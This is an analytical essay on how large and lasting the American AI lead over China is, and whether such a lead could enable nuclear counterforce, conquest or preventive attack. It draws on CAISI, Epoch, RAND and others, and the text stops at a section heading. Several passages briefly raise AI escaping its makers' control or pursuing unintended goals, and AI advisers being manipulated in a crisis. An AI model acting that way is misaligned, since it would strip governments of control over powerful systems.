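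In October 1962 Kennedy thought that waiting would make his position worse. According to Zelikow, Kennedy concluded that if the Soviet missiles stayed in Cuba, he would face a more dangerous crisis over Berlin in November and might have to decide whether to start a nuclear war. This made him willing to risk war over Cuba, but he chose a blockade instead of bombing the missile sites. An air strike would have left Khrushchev to decide whether the Soviet soldiers there should accept defeat or defend themselves with nuclear weapons.

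Uncertainty helped the Soviet Union make threats and helped restrain the United States from attacking. Khrushchev only had to make Americans fear that some missiles would get through, but an American president planning a first strike had to be almost certain that none would, and he could not be, even with the satellite photographs.

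## How large and how lasting the American AI lead over China is

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese AI models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Analysts give models from both countries the same tests and compare their scores. They usually state the gap as the number of months earlier that an American company released a model of about the same ability. They rely on tests because photographs can't show how capable a model is, whereas American satellite photographs of Soviet launch sites settled the argument over the missile gap.

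### Measurements of the gap

Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many tests into one index. By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, keeping some private so that models cannot have seen the answers in training. It estimates each model's ability from the tasks it solves and their difficulty, then finds the closest American model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. On cyber tasks, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack, the closest match was Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a gap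 of four months. In the spring, CAISI had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that they trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

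Other measures differ on the size of the gap and whether it is growing. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the best Chinese model scored 3 per cent below its American rivals on a test called LiveBench, compared with 15 per cent earlier in the year. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the gap at up to nine months. It used an index from the company Artificial Analysis, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the leading Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

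| Date | Source | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | The best at each date | 7 months on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months on cyber tasks |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 per cent on LiveBench |
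| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese models in general | Up to 9 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5. On a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview 80.1. When the best models all score near the maximum, a test can understate how much they differ in ability.

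Converting scores into months is also difficult because the result depends on how fast the best scores are rising. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the leaders by 8 points, or four months, on Epoch AI's index. But according to Epoch AI, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months. If the leaders have sped up, a four-month lag now represents a larger difference in ability than it did in 2025.

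Chinese developers rate their models more highly than CAISI does. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's private programming test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. DeepSeek described V4 Pro as roughly level with the American models of the time, while CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that Artificial Analysis found a steady gap rather than the widening one CAISI reported.

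A single release can quickly change opinions about the American lead. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of programming. But it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, according to the blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index that month. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that it was ninth by mid-September.

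### Unreleased models and distillation

Comparing release dates can understate the American lead because it leaves out the time companies spend using a model privately. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum comment, gives an example. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and it scored slightly higher on Artificial Analysis's index than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Those dates suggest a gap of less than two months. But by February Anthropic was already using the much stronger Mythos internally, while Moonshot probably released its model within weeks of finishing it. Counting Mythos, the commenter puts the gap at about six months.

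The public figures therefore probably understate the American lead, and outsiders cannot tell by how much. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. To know the size of the gap, each country's leader would need spies inside the other country's companies.

Distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's outputs, makes it hard to tell how much of China's progress depends on access to American models. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had used distillation to extract capabilities from advanced American models. Several Chinese companies deny that it explains their progress. American companies are now making distillation harder, partly by hiding the reasoning their models produce before answering. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, that would suggest their developers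 relied heavily on distillation, although tighter limits on chips could also widen the gap.

Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. Kimi K3 did well in general rankings, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind at hacking. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain its uneven performance.

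Training aimed at particular tests could produce a similar pattern. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of a later Z.ai model, says that many AI companies, not only Chinese ones, buy training data for tests where they lag. It describes the model's scores as genuine but says the model probably has a narrower range of abilities than its American rivals.

These doubts allow for fears that the measurements do not support. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people in Washington believe China is catching up, even though tests keep showing it months behind. They suspect that the tests miss something or that China has a hidden advantage that will soon show. When she asked people there how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

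### What could lengthen the lead

America's strongest advantage is in chips. The United States and its partners stop China from buying the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Chinese companies have partly avoided these restrictions by renting computing power in data centres elsewhere in Asia, but the US Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on such rentals. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result.

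China's own chips are much slower than American ones. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50 quadrillion when running models. Huawei could make up the difference only by producing far more chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient hardware, but Qian argues that electricity cannot replace missing chips and memory. She also doubts that China is winning back its researchers. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

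AI could also lengthen the lead by speeding up AI research. A good model can write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so the company with the best model may build the next one sooner. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. It links this acceleration to new training methods and to models that reason before answering, so the acceleration is not in itself evidence that AI is doing the research.

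The Decoder reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said their own models are already speeding up their research and development. These statements do not show how large the effect is.

Faster research would widen the American lead only if the United States gained more from its models than China did from its own. If both countries simply doubled their pace, China would reach each American model's level in half the time. The United States could plausibly gain more, because it has better models and more chips for experiments.

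### What could shorten it

Theft could shorten the lead more suddenly than anything else. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copied the file would have all the model's abilities at once. Soviet spies may have saved their country a year or two on the atomic bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium. A country that stole an AI model would have nothing comparable to produce, although it would need many chips to run many copies.

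When a company publishes a model's weights, competitors can use the model without stealing it. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of announcing the model, which would let American companies and other Chinese companies build on it. If an American company published the weights of its best model, it would lose its lead in that model the same day.

More efficient methods let a country with fewer chips do more with them. UK AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. Bloomberg Intelligence says Chinese researchers have adapted their models to Chinese hardware, and concludes that American export restrictions may be less effective than intended. But once a Chinese company publishes a more efficient method, American companies can use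 it too, on a much larger stock of chips.

Forecasters disagree about how long China will take to catch up, and their own estimates are sometimes inconsistent. Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave a 73 per cent chance that China would have a model at the level of Claude Fable by March 2027, about nine months after Anthropic released Fable 5. In April 2026 its forecasters had expected an open model at the level of Mythos that December, with a range from May 2026 to May 2028.

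China needs seven months to match a particular American model. By then American companies have usually released a better one, which is why the United States has stayed ahead since 2023. Its lead in AI as a whole may last for years, even if its lead in any one ability is short. Fear of losing a lead should therefore be strongest in a government that values one particular ability, such as breaking into a certain kind of network. A government that expects its companies to keep producing better models has less reason to hurry, much as Britain did when Germany copied Dreadnought but could not match British shipyards.

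### When a lead reinforces itself

Sytsma's model asks when a temporary lead in AGI would grow by itself. It follows several gaps between a leading and a trailing economy: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, how much hardware they have for running it and, in some versions, how much capital they have. If hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, two equations determine whether the lead lasts:

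change in quality gap = a × quality gap + b × use gap

change in use gap = c × quality gap + d × use gap

The number *a* describes how the quality gap changes on its own. It is negative if the trailing economy catches up by copying, and positive if better AI helps the leader build even better AI. The number *b* is how much the leader learns from wider use, and *c* is how much better AI encourages wider use. The number *d* is always negative, because the trailing economy gradually adopts the technology too.

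When *a* is positive, the lead in quality widens on its own. When *a* is negative, the lead can still grow if b × c is larger than a × d. Suppose copying and adoption would each close their gap at 20 per cent a year, so a × d is 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, b × c is 0.01 and the lead shrinks. If both are 0.3, b × c is 0.09 and the lead grows despite constant copying by the trailing economy.

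A shortage of hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but it does not guarantee that the trailing economy catches up. The leader earns more, so it can buy more hardware, use its AI more widely and learn more from that use. If this process is strong enough, the shortage holds back the trailing economy instead of the leader.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values and head starts of three, six, twelve or twenty-four months. With fast investment, the leader's income reached 100 times its rival's within twenty years in 45.8 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and 62.0 per cent of runs with a twenty-four-month head start. Making the head start eight times as long raised the share by only about a third. The gap closed in roughly a fifth of runs, however long the head start was.

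These percentages depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the values, so they are not probabilities. He drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five eighths of the runs. By his counts, nearly four in five of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the others. The result therefore depends mostly on whether AI research speeds itself up in a way that rivals cannot copy. Sytsma based the upper limit of 0.50 on estimates that automated research would make software progress three to six times faster, and on his own guess that the leader would keep a quarter of the gain.

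The model also gives the trailing power a reason to act early. Sytsma tested what would happen if the trailing power restricted the leader's access to chips and other inputs once the leader's income was five times its own. Strong restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases where *a* was negative, but in only 12 per cent where it was positive. Acting earlier helped, though even then they failed in most cases where *a* was positive. A government that believed *a* was positive might consider more drastic measures, including an attack on its rival's AI programme.

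Even in the runs where *a* was positive, the leader took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap. Sytsma adds that such economic dominance would not by itself let the leader coerce anyone, so it is not the same as a decisive strategic advantage.

### From better models to military power

A better AI model does not improve a country's armed forces until soldiers can use it. First, the armed forces have to connect it to their sensors and weapons, test it, train people and change their orders and organisation. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that large American weapons programmes were expected to take almost twelve years on average to deliver even a first version. Software can be much faster. The Pentagon set up Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone video, in April 2017, and analysts were using it in the Middle East by December.

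A difference in how quickly two armed forces adopt AI could easily outweigh a seven-month lead in models. Suppose the United States has a suitable model in January 2027 and takes three years to put it into service. China has an equivalent in August 2027 but takes only two years. China's forces would then have the system in August 2029, five months before America's.

Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the state that invents a technology is often not the one that benefits most. Adoption depends on how much the innovation costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies used it more effectively. In later work, Horowitz compares AI to the internal combustion engine, which has many military uses, rather than to a single weapon. If that is right, a country could be ahead in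 using AI for intelligence but behind in using it for drones.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding finds that technologies such as electricity shifted the balance of power over decades and favoured countries that spread them widely through their economies over countries that merely led in inventing them. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI because it trains more people who can apply it. Qian describes the opposite belief in Washington, that China is better at putting AI to use and that America leads only in the best models. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND describe five AI races between the two countries, and a country can win one while losing another.

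Cyber operations are the main exception to slow adoption. An intelligence agency could use a new model to look for flaws in an enemy's networks almost as soon as training ended, because it would have no factory to build and few people to retrain. A lead of a few months could therefore be useful. UK AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two best public models completed all 32 steps in six and seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 did so in one of ten.

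But the simulation was easier than a real operation. It had no defenders, setting off alarms did not count against the models, and the designers had deliberately left a way in. A real military network might also be cut off from the internet, so an attacker would need a way to reach it as well as flaws to exploit. Even a successful attack would not hold territory, so a government would still have to turn the disruption into a political gain.

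The same months also help defenders. UK AISI treats the gap between the best closed and open models as time to find and fix flaws before attackers everywhere have equally good tools. An attack that would work today may fail once the target's engineers have used a similar model to fix their systems, so a government with a cyber lead has a reason to attack early.

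## Whether an AI lead could be used to overturn the international order

To remake the international order, the United States or China would need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all its rivals. Having better hacking tools for a few months would not be enough. Govind Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines the term more strictly, as the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

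### From a small lead to a large one

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, made the best-known early case that AI could provide such an advantage. In his account, AI speeds up its own development until the leading country has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. That country then runs billions of copies as scientists and engineers to develop weapons. He expects them to make a century of military progress in less than ten years, while automated factories produce the new weapons in enormous numbers.

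Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage from a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

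Aschenbrenner's own figures don't support his claim that a lead of months would be decisive. If a century of progress takes ten years, each year of lead is worth ten ordinary years, so the United States would need a lead of two or three years to match the coalition's 20- or 30-year advantage over Iraq. Seven months, the average gap between American and Chinese models since 2023, would be worth about six years. For a seven-month lead to match the coalition's advantage, military technology would have to advance 34 to 51 times as fast as normal, and the armed forces would have to field it just as fast. His claim therefore depends on a sudden jump in AI ability. He suggests that the first superintelligence might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking alone, before anyone had built a new weapon.

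A country with a short AI lead might also use it to get a longer one. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that a country far enough ahead could interfere with its rivals' AI development and so gain time to build up its economy, industry and armed forces.

The first step of this argument is more plausible now than it was in 2024. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that AI has improved drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants AI companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up, but he would limit any slowdown by companies in democracies to the size of their lead over China. He warns that if Chinese projects got ahead, they would "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

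Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes this passage and objects that it omits most of the argument. Amodei does not say which abilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long. He also does not explain how a country with a better model would get a fleet of drones, which also requires minerals, factories, engineers and trained units. The objection is fair, though it applies less to Aschenbrenner, who describes the factories.

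Safety work would also use up some of the lead. Aschenbrenner imagines the United States pausing for six months during the acceleration to make sure it can control its AI. With a seven-month lead, it would have one month left. If it did not pause, it might lose control of the AI that was supposed to give it dominance. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that a government would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

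### Cheaper weapons and the nuclear balance

A country with the best conventional forces in the world would still face its rivals' nuclear weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Sam Winter-Levy calls nuclear deterrence a key check on technologically powerful states. He argues that AI will not necessarily let one state dominate another if deterrence holds, but that a leading state could become unrivalled if it fails.

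Aschenbrenner expects nuclear deterrence to fail. He thinks superintelligence could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces, and supply thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) relies less on unknown inventions. Pimpale, who works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been possible in principle but far too expensive. An attacker would have to destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos before they could fire, then stop any missiles launched by those that survived. It would also have to overcome the moral taboo against using nuclear weapons, which Pimpale thinks more accurate weapons could weaken by killing far fewer people.

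His argument depends on what each side pays to counter the other. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. The defender loses, because its rival can add missiles more cheaply than it can add interceptors. But if AI lets the leading power build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the leading power can afford to build more interceptors than its rival can build missiles.

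Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, but in this example the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold cut would lower its price to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and the leading power would still have to pay for interceptors that missed.

Even the tenfold cut is hard to derive from Pimpale's evidence, the accounts of two American rocket companies. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on production and launches. If AI made everything except production and launches free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the companies would also have to cut production and launch costs by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale gives some reason to think production costs could fall a long way.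 An instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the maker has to recover the cost of design and testing from a small number of sales.

He also assumes that the rival's costs do not fall. That makes sense if the rival is many years behind in AI. But if Chinese companies matched each American model about seven months later, Chinese weapons makers could start making similar savings after about the same delay.

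A paper from OpenAI describes a scenario in which progress in undersea sensing becomes ten times faster from 2030. The United States plans to build twelve new missile submarines. Before the last of them was first deployed, sensing technology would already be fifty years ahead of the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's life. The scenario is a supposition rather than a forecast, but it shows how badly fast research could upset plans that governments make decades ahead. If China caught up, American submarines would be in danger as well as Chinese ones.

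### Why a disarming strike is hard to trust

Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues is the fullest reply. He argues that AGI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence to cancel the effects of nuclear weapons. Thousands of things would have to go right on the only attempt at a disarming strike. A government could not rehearse it against the real enemy, whereas it can improve an air traffic system by running it every day.

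If a plan needs 1,000 separate steps to succeed and each has a 99.9 per cent chance, the whole plan will work about 37 per cent of the time. Real planners would build in spare capacity so that one failed step need not ruin the plan, but they would have to guess how much they needed and could not check whether they were right.

The defender would also respond. It could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, separate its command systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Fearon points to Russia, which developed new delivery systems partly because it feared American missile defences. Some of these responses would work however intelligent the attacker's AI was. For example, if a general chooses between two plans by tossing a coin in private, the AI cannot predict his choice.

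AI might also help with hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist, who argues that AI could make military deception more effective. If so, a state with better AI would not necessarily see its enemy more clearly, because the enemy would be using AI to mislead it.

Fearon's argument is weakest on speed, since all these responses take time. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, accepts that very fast progress could leave a rival vulnerable before it had adapted, but argues that the attacker would also need time to test the technology and work it into its forces and plans. The attacker probably needs more time, because it must deal with nearly all of the defender's weapons, while the defender only has to keep a few safe. Pimpale would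 answer that this matters less if the attacker can build much more cheaply.

Fearon also admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders, though he considers this fanciful. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People could hardly have conceived of viruses before modern medicine, yet biological weapons turned out to be a real danger. Nobody can rule out such abilities, but a president deciding whether to order the attack could not rule out some equally unimagined reason for it to fail.

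### What doubt does to the decision

Uncertainty restrains an attacker here because it lowers confidence in success, and failure would be ruinous. Suppose Norland would gain 10 by disarming Sudland but lose 1,000 if even a few of Sudland's nuclear weapons survived. Attacking beats doing nothing only if the chance of success is above about 99 per cent. Norland's planners put it at 99.9 per cent. But if there is a 2 per cent chance that they have overlooked a fatal flaw in the plan, the real figure is about 98 per cent, and Norland should not attack.

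Norland's seabed sensor was as likely to be better than expected as worse, but an estimate of 99.9 per cent has much more room to be too high than too low. Doubt can therefore hold Norland's leaders back even if they are not unusually cautious.

The calculation assumes that Norland finds peace acceptable. If Norland believed that Sudland would soon be able to disarm it, it might value waiting at minus 500 and would then attack if its chance of success were above about 50 per cent. Japan's leaders reasoned like this in 1941. Fearon thinks a planned disarming strike is unlikely, and he worries more about a crisis in which each government fears that the other is about to strike first. An AI lead could make that fear worse even if the strike would not work.

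### Leaders who do not feel the doubt

Moltke and Hitler both pressed for war without good evidence that they could win it, and a future leader might do the same with AI. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". This is a slogan against slowing down, and is little evidence of how he would behave in a nuclear crisis. But a leader who took it literally would expect far more from a lead than Fearon or Weisiger does.

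Leaders might also let AI judge their odds of winning. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* describes an earlier essay in which Amodei worries about AI strategic advisers, a kind of "virtual Bismarck". Rendall and colleagues expect officials to rely too heavily on such systems in a crisis, when they have little time and huge amounts of AI-generated information. An enemy might have manipulated the AI or already hacked into the forces included in its estimate, so both sides could go to war expecting to win.

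An AI that had solved famous mathematical problems and made good economic forecasts would earn a lot of trust. But a president could learn very little from that record about whether to trust the AI's advice on a disarming strike, because there are no past strikes to test that advice on. Fearon notes that it would be very hard to tell whether an AI's forecasts of such events were better than human ones or badly misleading.

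A well-designed AI might advise the president against using force. It could be more cautious than the generals, as Bismarck was when he refused to start a preventive war. Kreps argues that AGI could also improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between states. Much depends on whether a leader would accept unwelcome advice. The men who questioned Hitler's plans in 1937 soon lost their posts, and an AI adviser would be easier to replace than they were.

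Automation could also remove the need for people who might refuse to take part. Amodei worries that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Most governments that considered preventive war in the past had to persuade officers, ministers or allies who could see the problems for themselves.

### Winning a conventional war

Most disputes between great powers are not about survival, and an AI lead might matter more in these disputes. But Weisiger thinks even a perfect military AI would be limited by the enemy's efforts to be unpredictable. Armies vary what they do so that no single plan always beats them, and even the best possible general would lose a significant part of the time. Weisiger gives the example of the German attack on France in 1940, which succeeded through deception but was a tremendous risk. If the Allies had understood the plan sooner,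 they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. An AI might have recognised the plan as the best available, but the attack could still have failed.

He expects the leader's early systems to have blind spots, as current AI does, and expects opponents to look for them. Modern firepower would also destroy the leader's best equipment quickly, so the advantage would be limited by how fast factories could replace it. The automated factories Aschenbrenner describes would speed up replacement, but the leader would have to build them first, and a lead of a few months leaves little time for that.

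Weisiger adds that much of the benefit of fast decisions would come from AI well short of AGI. A trailing power with such systems would be in a much better position than Iraq was in 1991. The Gulf War shows the effect of a large lead, but China's armed forces would be only months or a few years behind, and they have nuclear weapons.

Both Fearon and Weisiger think AI would help defenders hold ground. Attackers have to move into the open, where better sensors and more accurate weapons can find and hit them. If so, an attacker would gain most from AI before the defender had adopted it, and might find conquest harder than ever afterwards. That would give a state planning an attack a reason to use a short lead quickly.

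### How AGI could become political power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) starts from a world in which AGI exists or is about to, and asks how the United States or China could gain or lose power from it. CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. It lists five mechanisms:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the information that people around the world receive
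- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the others

Losing control of the AI would most likely hurt the country that built it, at least at first. The political effects could also weaken that country. CNAS urges governments to cushion AGI's effects on society so that people do not turn against each other.

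Economic growth is probably the most reliable way to use an AI lead to overturn the international order, and it does not require a war. But a much richer United States could buy more influence and weapons and still be unable to invade a nuclear-armed China. Influence over information also has limits. Weisiger doubts any message could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and people who suspected foreign AI propaganda might resist harder.

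CNAS also argues that for a state to turn an AGI lead into power, AGI has to do something specific and valuable at a lower cost than the alternatives. A government with an excellent system for designing aircraft might still be held back by a shortage of pilots or shipyards.

A government also might not know when it had a monopoly. CNAS considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, or both do. It warns that these phases could be hard to tell apart, because AGI may arrive gradually and in ways outsiders cannot see. The United States learned that its atomic monopoly had ended when it detected radioactive dust from a Soviet test. An AI monopoly could end inside a data centre without such visible evidence, so the leading power might make threats after losing its advantage.

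The leading state might also lose its monopoly to theft. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, and China could do the same if the United States gets it first.

### What a brief lead might still encourage

A government that could not disarm its rivals might still use its lead to make demands. Pimpale expects a state that could win almost any war to have enormous bargaining power, but without that ability its threats would be much weaker. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction rather than a wrestling match, because the outcome depends on how much risk each side will accept. The side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker. The United States has a far larger arsenal than North Korea but has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

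Concessions won with a short lead may not last either. If Norland forces Sudland to sign a treaty in January and Sudland catches up in August, Sudland can repudiate the treaty in September. Norland would do better to demand concessions that Sudland could not easily reverse, such as the transfer of an island or the destruction of its submarines. But Sudland would resist those demands harder because the losses would be difficult to undo.

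A government may also be tempted to bluff about a lead that nobody can measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so a government could exaggerate its abilities, as Khrushchev did with Soviet missiles. A false claim to have superintelligence could also provoke a build-up, as his boasts did.

The United States could use an AI lead to change international rules as well as to defend them. Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies to use its lead to enforce AI safety standards on the rest of the world. If the United States backed those standards with threats of force, it would be acting as a revisionist power even though it mostly likes the existing order. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner does not explain how this plan would work. The United States would have to frighten China into accepting the rules, or disarm it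 and overthrow its government with losses the United States could bear, and either approach would run into the problems that Fearon describes.

Cyber operations are a more likely use of a brief lead than an invasion. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Chhabra of Anthropic argues that a six-to-nine-month lead in cyber capabilities matters for national security. An intelligence agency could use that time to steal secrets that would stay useful long after its rival caught up. It could also try an operation on a small scale first, and a failure would usually do much less damage to its country than a failed invasion.

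The effect of cyber capabilities on war is less clear. Russia has had strong reasons to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine since 2022, but Weisiger notes that no cyberattack has disabled a whole society. Fearon thinks that if both sides could break into each other's military systems, both would trust their own plans less, which would make peace slightly more likely. If only one side could break in, and could also detect intruders in its own networks, it might be more willing to start a conventional operation while its advantage lasted.

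These smaller advantages could do the most damage in Taiwan. China claims the island, and American forces in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. Fearon thinks that a state with an early lead in military AI might seize territory that a nuclear-armed rival would not risk destruction to keep. China might judge that the United States sees Taiwan this way. Unlike a treaty, Chinese control of the island would outlast the lead, so the United States would have to decide whether to fight to reverse it.

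China's models trail America's, but China could get ahead in one military use of AI, such as finding targets for its missiles. There is little sign that it is planning around a decisive lead. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does in Silicon Valley.

An American lead could also make a war over Taiwan more likely, even if the United States used it only to improve the island's defences. Bauschard warns that China might see an overwhelming American lead as a closing window. If Chinese leaders expected AI to make a landing impossible in five years, they would have a reason to attempt it sooner. They would have less reason if they expected to catch up, or if they already thought a landing would fail. Fearon argues that the United States and its partners could use existing technology to make their missile forces much harder to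 target, by hiding them, moving them and putting some on submarines. China would then have fewer weaknesses to exploit if it gained a lead in AI.

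## Whether a state would attack to stop a rival's AI programme

China might invade Taiwan because it expects to lose the chance later, or it might attack the American AI programme itself. The United States could attack China's programme to keep its lead. Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for preventive attack in a race to AGI and found that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

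### What a government would weigh

The study, which RAND published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, uses four variables:

- the kind of shift in power that the state expects
- how well force would work
- what force would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems

Issue 430 of Jack Clark's AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, quotes the study at length. Conflict includes war and excessive demands from a rival that has become stronger.

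Suppose Norland is close to AGI and Sudland is far behind. Sudland would lose 100 if Norland became dominant and exploited its position. Sudland sees a 50 per cent chance that AGI would make Norland dominant, and a 40 per cent chance that a dominant Norland would exploit its position. Sudland's expected loss from waiting is therefore 100 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 20. An attack would halve that loss, reducing it by 10, but Sudland expects to lose 15 from retaliation, so it does not attack. The table uses different assumptions.

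| Sudland's beliefs | Loss an attack would avoid | Cost of attacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 15 | Holds back |
| AGI is certain to make Norland dominant | 20 | 15 | Attacks |
| A dominant Norland is certain to exploit Sudland | 25 | 15 | Attacks |
| AGI is certain to make Norland dominant, but an attack would remove only a fifth of the danger | 8 | 15 | Holds back |
| As in the first row, but an attack would cost only 5 | 10 | 5 | Attacks |

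In the fourth row, Sudland is sure that Norland is about to become dominant but holds back because an attack would not help enough. Believing that war is inevitable can also affect the cost column, because Sudland then expects to suffer many of the losses whether or not it attacks now, as Moltke believed of Germany in 1914.

According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets it first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, the trailing state has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

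### Preserving a monopoly and preventing one

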